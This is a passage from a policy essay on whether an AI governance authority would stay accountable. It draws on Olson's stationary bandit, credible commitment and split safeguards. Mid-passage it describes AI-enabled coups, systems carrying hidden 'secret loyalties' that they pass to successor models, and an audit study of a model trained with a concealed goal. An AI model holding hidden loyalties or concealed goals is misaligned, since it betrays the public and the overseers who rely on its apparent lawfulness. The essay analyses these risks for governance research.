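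The authority would still have some control over how people used AI models. Large models need expensive hardware, so a person with one computer couldn't run thousands of copies of the most capable ones. Limits on chips and checks on companies that rent out computing power would restrict large-scale use, but they would do little to stop someone who needed only a few answers about how to make a weapon.

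Gilpin's pattern isn't inevitable, because AI could also make enforcement cheaper. An authority might use AI to examine electricity records, chip shipments and developers' reports, work that would otherwise require thousands of inspectors. It might also collect a share of the income from AI as the industry grows. Its costs would be less likely to outgrow its income if detection improved faster than concealment.

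### Who comes next

An order that has enough resources and faces no serious rival can still break down when its leader dies or leaves office. Rome had no settled rule for choosing an emperor, and after Nero died in AD 68 it had four emperors in little more than a year, amid civil war. If each change of ruler had an independent 10% chance of breaking up an order, the order would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten changes.

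Elections make succession much safer, but they don't solve Jervis's problem that leaders can't bind their successors. In Shenzhen, Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". An unwritten understanding that depends on two people is unlikely to reassure China about what an American government will do with its lead in 2030.

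Companies can have disorderly successions too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after almost all the staff had threatened to leave. The board had the legal right to choose the company's leader, but it couldn't make the employees accept its choice. If a government put one company in charge of the most advanced AI, much more than that company's products would depend on how it chose its leaders.

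If an authority relied on AI systems to make its decisions, each new model would amount to a change of leadership. Developers replace their models far more often than countries change governments, and a new model might pursue different aims from the old one. If the authority replaced its model twice a year, and each replacement had an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such failure in ten years would be about 18%. The authority could avoid this risk by keeping the same model indefinitely, but it would also keep any faults in that model, and rivals with newer models might overtake it.

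## When the authority turns on those it governs

An authority's durability is an advantage only while it serves the people it governs. A wide lead and an orderly succession would protect it from challengers, but they would also protect it from those people if it began to serve itself. A ruler with no goodwill at all is a useful starting point for judging how bad that could get.

### Why a thief might provide public goods

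Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, uses the example of China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit whose men robbed a place and moved on.

A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He can steal from the same people every year, so he takes only part of what they make and leaves them a reason to make more. He will also pay for roads or police if they raise taxable income enough. Olson called this ruler's stake an encompassing interest, meaning a share of the territory's income large enough to make him care about the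 total. A ruler who receives a third of any extra income will spend another dollar on public goods only if that raises total income by at least three dollars.

Suppose output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate, so each percentage point of tax discourages one unit of output. A ruler who lives on tax alone collects 100t(1 − t), which is largest at a rate of 50%. Output falls to 50 and he gets 25. A ruling group that also earns a share s of market income has more to lose from high taxes, and does best at the rate

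**t = (1 − 2s) / (2 − 2s)**

| Ruling group's share of market income | Tax rate it chooses | Output | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31 |
| 40% | about 17% | 83 | 42 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 50 |

Raising the rate above 40% would cost the group more in its own lost earnings than it would collect from other people. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved more generally that a majority that earns its living in the market always takes less than an autocrat. If the majority's share of market income is large enough, which in this example means half, it takes nothing for itself.

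A narrow group that controls an authority does more damage than a purely selfish regulator with a stake in the whole economy would. Under Olson's formula, a lobby that earns 1% of national income gains by pursuing favours until society loses 100 for each 1 the lobby wins. If AI developers earning 2% of national income captured an authority, they would profit from a rule even if it cost the country almost 50 for every 1 it brought them.

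All this assumes a ruler who wants income. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Mao's Great Leap Forward starved tens of millions of the people whose work he was taxing. Olson recognised that autocrats spend enormous sums on armies and prestige, but his model does not account for a ruler who would accept a smaller income to remake society. An authority over AI might attract people with that ambition.

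Even a calculating ruler treats his subjects well only if he expects to stay in power. Suppose he could seize the territory's farms and workshops and sell them for 200, or tax them for 25 a year. Ignoring interest, he gains more by seizing them if he expects to rule for less than eight years. Olson thought this gave subjects a good reason to sincerely wish the king a long life. It may also help explain why so many countries let the crown pass to the king's son, even though he was rarely the most talented candidate.

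### Promises from someone nobody can sue

A ruler would often gain from a binding promise not to seize anything. Suppose a loan of 100 would let a king build a harbour worth 130 to him, and he offers to repay 110. He gains 20 if he repays and 130 if he refuses. A lender who sees nothing to stop him from refusing won't lend, so the king loses the 20 he could have made. A court that could force him to repay would make the lender willing to lend and leave the king better off, but an autocrat, as Olson pointed out, can by definition overrule any judge.

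English kings had this problem in the seventeenth century. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his debts. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, let the government make promises people could believe. The new monarchs couldn't raise taxes without Parliament, and from the early eighteenth century the Crown couldn't dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast explain, in a passage reproduced in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, that a rule with the same wording has very different effects if the ruler can easily revise it.

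They found supporting evidence in the capital markets. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

Critics have disputed both the timing and the cause. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of holding British debt stayed high after 1688 and rose over the following decades. Rates went up and down with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. The economic historian Gregory Clark also found no sudden fall in interest rates after the revolution, and concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600. Others say the most important reforms had come gradually before 1688. The political scientist Gary Cox replies that the revolution was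 a turning point, but because of different reforms from the ones North and Weingast credited.

Interest rates are an awkward test of whether lenders trusted the government more. A government that suddenly borrows many times as much to fight a war would normally have to pay a higher rate, so rates could be high even if trust had improved. But the war also led Parliament to vote for much higher taxes, and the revenue may have reassured lenders more than the constitution did. The episode is decent evidence that a ruler who can't act alone can borrow more, but it does little to show that new rules would have been enough by themselves.

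Olson argues that in England in 1689, after decades of civil war and plotting, no faction could defeat all the others, so none could set up a new autocracy. Each accepted a Parliament that included its rivals, and wanted independent judges and a Bill of Rights as protection against them. If he is right, the constitution worked because power was already dispersed. An AI authority could adopt the same rules and still ignore them if it controlled all the best models.

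### Leaders who tie their own hands

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry applied similar reasoning to states in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of a major war knows that its lead won't last. It can use the lead to extract as much as possible now, or it can accept limits on its power in return for other states' support for an order that will still suit it when it is weaker. Accepting limits also spares it from constantly having to force them to obey.

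Weaker states fear that the leading state will dominate or abandon them, so they need a reason to trust it. Ikenberry thought the United States could give them one after 1945, partly because its government was open. Allies could follow its debates and lobby its officials, and NATO committed it to defending them.

These institutional constraints can be weak. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, and later blocked the appointment of new judges at the World Trade Organization. Institutions may restrain a leader mainly because it loses trust when it defies them, and it will sometimes accept that loss.

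Like the dominant country in Carvalho and colleagues' model, Ikenberry's leader accepts limits largely because it may need the rules later. Other actors would therefore have to get an AI leader to accept limits before it believed its lead was permanent, while it still needed their chips, money or consent. If they waited to see whether the lead became decisive, they would be negotiating after they had lost their bargaining power.

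### Ruling without soldiers or taxpayers

Olson's rulers need people to produce their income. They also need people to collect it, guard the palace and arrest opponents. Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, but the commanders and soldiers they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers:

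- A head of state or company could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty. The system would seem to follow the law until it had a chance to help that person, and it might pass the loyalty on to later systems that it helped to build.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design while everyone else had weaker systems.

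None of these requires most of the army, or even a large conspiracy. The argument is still a forecast. Taking over a country involves a lot of physical work, which would require reliable robots or human accomplices. The July attack on Hugging Face also suggests that a plotter might struggle to control a large group of agents. That difficulty is only limited reassurance, because a plotter who put unreliable AI in charge of an army could lose control of the army to the AI.

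AI could also weaken a ruler's interest in the people he taxes. In the earlier example, he leaves them half their output because they would otherwise stop producing. Suppose his own machines now produce 500 and human output shrinks to 10(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. He still sets a tax of 50%, but it brings in only 2.5, about half a percent of his income. He could neglect schools and hospitals entirely and lose very little income.

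He could also be generous. If he gave people 1% of what the machines produce, they would get 5, twice what they keep after tax. But they would depend on his continued goodwill, because they couldn't threaten him with a strike or tax revolt. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people in this position lack freedom even if they are treated well, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. On that view, part of the loss occurs as soon as the authority can do as it likes, before it abuses anyone.

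### What a single project would remove

In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging the Western projects mainly because a merger would remove several checks at once. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. The project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay much closer attention to one project than to five.

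A merged project could have rules to offset this. They might let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or ban the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company facing competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly could stop opening its models to others by changing its policy. They say they haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would make the project respect its own checks once it had become enormously powerful.

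Good founders might not remain good. People who deal with equals have to listen to criticism, keep their word and care what others think of them, but someone who no longer needs anybody's cooperation doesn't have to. A project that everyone expects to become powerful will also attract people who want power, and they may be better than its founders at getting promoted.

A coalition of democracies would be more legitimate than a single company, especially if voters had approved it. But approval takes time, and governments might have to set up the project in a hurry. Letting companies sell adapted models would spread the benefits without changing who could cut off access.

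### The danger of leaving many projects alone

Many uncontrolled projects could be worse than one powerful project. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. He argued that a few people in any large population would use one, so civilisation could survive only with far more effective policing and global governance than exist today. He accepted that such powers could support a tyranny.

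Suppose 20 projects can each build a system able to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting it happen. The chance that at least one does is about 18% a year. Competition among them wouldn't help, since one failure is enough. This is a strong argument against leaving developers unregulated, but a weaker one against regulating several projects, because regulation could reduce the number with dangerous systems or make each project much safer.

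Several projects could also become one without a merger, if the leader automated its own research and pulled so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Among the possible remedies Forethought lists, a government could require the leader to offer cheap access to nearly its best models, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method. Either requirement would limit the lead, though selling weights would also put powerful models in more hands. The government would need enough authority over the leader to enforce these requirements.

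### Safeguards the authority would like to remove

Most safeguards work reasonably well when an authority intends to obey the law, but they face a harder test when it wants to get rid of them.

**Exit** restrains a ruler who needs the people who might leave. If the ruler who taxes at 50% has a neighbour who taxes at 20%, and moving costs a tenth of what a person would keep there, an emigrant ends up with 72% of their earnings. The ruler must then cut the tax to 28% to avoid losing people, which raises output from 50 to 72. Olson noted that capital often leaves dictatorships for stable democracies, even for modest returns. But a ruler can close the border, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after roughly three million people had left. An AI authority could seize data centres or block the export of chips, and if its reach were global, developers would have nowhere to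 go. A right of exit for developers would also not protect ordinary citizens, whom an abusive authority could harm much more.

Rival centres of power are harder to abolish because they have resources of their own. Courts, legislatures and separate developers could refuse to cooperate, and England after 1688 suggests this can work. But the rivals have to share a territory, because otherwise, Olson warned, evenly matched leaders may each become the autocrat of a smaller domain. If the US and Chinese governments each controlled all the advanced AI at home, they might restrain each other without either having to fear its own citizens. Rivals can also collude, and they bring back some of the security costs the authority was supposed to remove.

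**Outside audits** can uncover abuse, but someone else has to stop it. Auditors would need deep access to the authority as well as the companies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The result is encouraging evidence that skilled auditors with full access can find a hidden goal, but a government hiding a loyalty in a model would have more resources than a research team and could decide which auditors got security clearances.

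**Splitting functions** could mean that one body sets the limit on training, another inspects, a court punishes violations and a fourth body controls the chips. Anyone who wanted to abuse the system would need several of them to cooperate, but so would anyone who needed it to act quickly. Suppose five officials hold keys to an emergency shutdown. Each has an independent 10% chance of joining an abuse of it, and a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

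| Keys required | Chance that enough officials join an abuse | Chance that too few act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys protects well against abuse only if the officials decide independently. If one president appoints all five officials, the chance of abuse could be close to 10% however many keys the rules require. Independence could also fail if the inspectors, prosecutors and judges all rely on the same AI model, because a single secret loyalty in that model could compromise them all.

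**Expiry dates** force an authority to ask for its powers again, so their value depends on whom it has to ask. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Reichstag contained only Nazis and non-party deputies who sat as their guests, and it renewed the act. An expiry date can also give an authority's leaders a reason to take what they can before it arrives, like Olson's insecure autocrat. Legal expiry wouldn't remove model weights from the authority's computers, so other bodies would need to hold the chips or the keys.

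All five safeguards depend heavily on someone outside the authority keeping the means to resist it. A narrow inspectorate with no models of its own would leave many such people. A merged project would leave fewer, so its designers would be relying on the safeguards where they were weakest.

### How much risk of abuse is acceptable

With p again as the chance of abuse, suppose that lawful rule saves S compared with voluntary coordination and abusive rule loses L. The expected gain is (1 − p)S − pL, so the authority is worth having only if

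**p < S / (S + L)**

With S = 10 and L = 190, the chance of abuse has to be below 10/200, or 5%. (For the earlier invented figures, with S = 40 and L = 1,000, the limit is about 3.8% instead of 4%, because this rule assumes that abuse destroys the savings too.)

The answer changes a great deal with how long abuse lasts. Keep S at 10 and suppose that abuse costs 10 a year.

| How long abuse lasts | L | Highest acceptable chance of abuse |
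|---|---|---|
| 19 years | 190 | 5% |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 10,000 | 0.1% |

This may be unfair to the authority, since lawful rule could also save money for centuries. If the yearly savings and yearly losses lasted equally long, their duration would cancel out. But a lawful authority can still turn abusive, and once it has removed its safeguards, it may never turn back. Even a 0.1% chance of turning abusive each year adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

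S might also be far larger than 10. If an authority cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 4%, and extinction were exactly as bad as permanent tyranny, S would be 6% of L. The authority would then be worth having if the chance of tyranny were below about 5.7%. The size of the two losses doesn't matter in this case, only how much the authority changes the chance of each. People who think extinction is much worse than tyranny will accept a higher risk of tyranny, while people who doubt that the authority would prevent extinction will accept almost none.

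Past tyrannies are little help in setting an upper limit on L, because something eventually ended or softened them. Rulers died, lost wars, or gave orders their soldiers wouldn't carry out. Within a month of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors began releasing prisoners from the labour camps. If AI systems kept enforcing a dead ruler's orders, his successors might not be able to free his prisoners.
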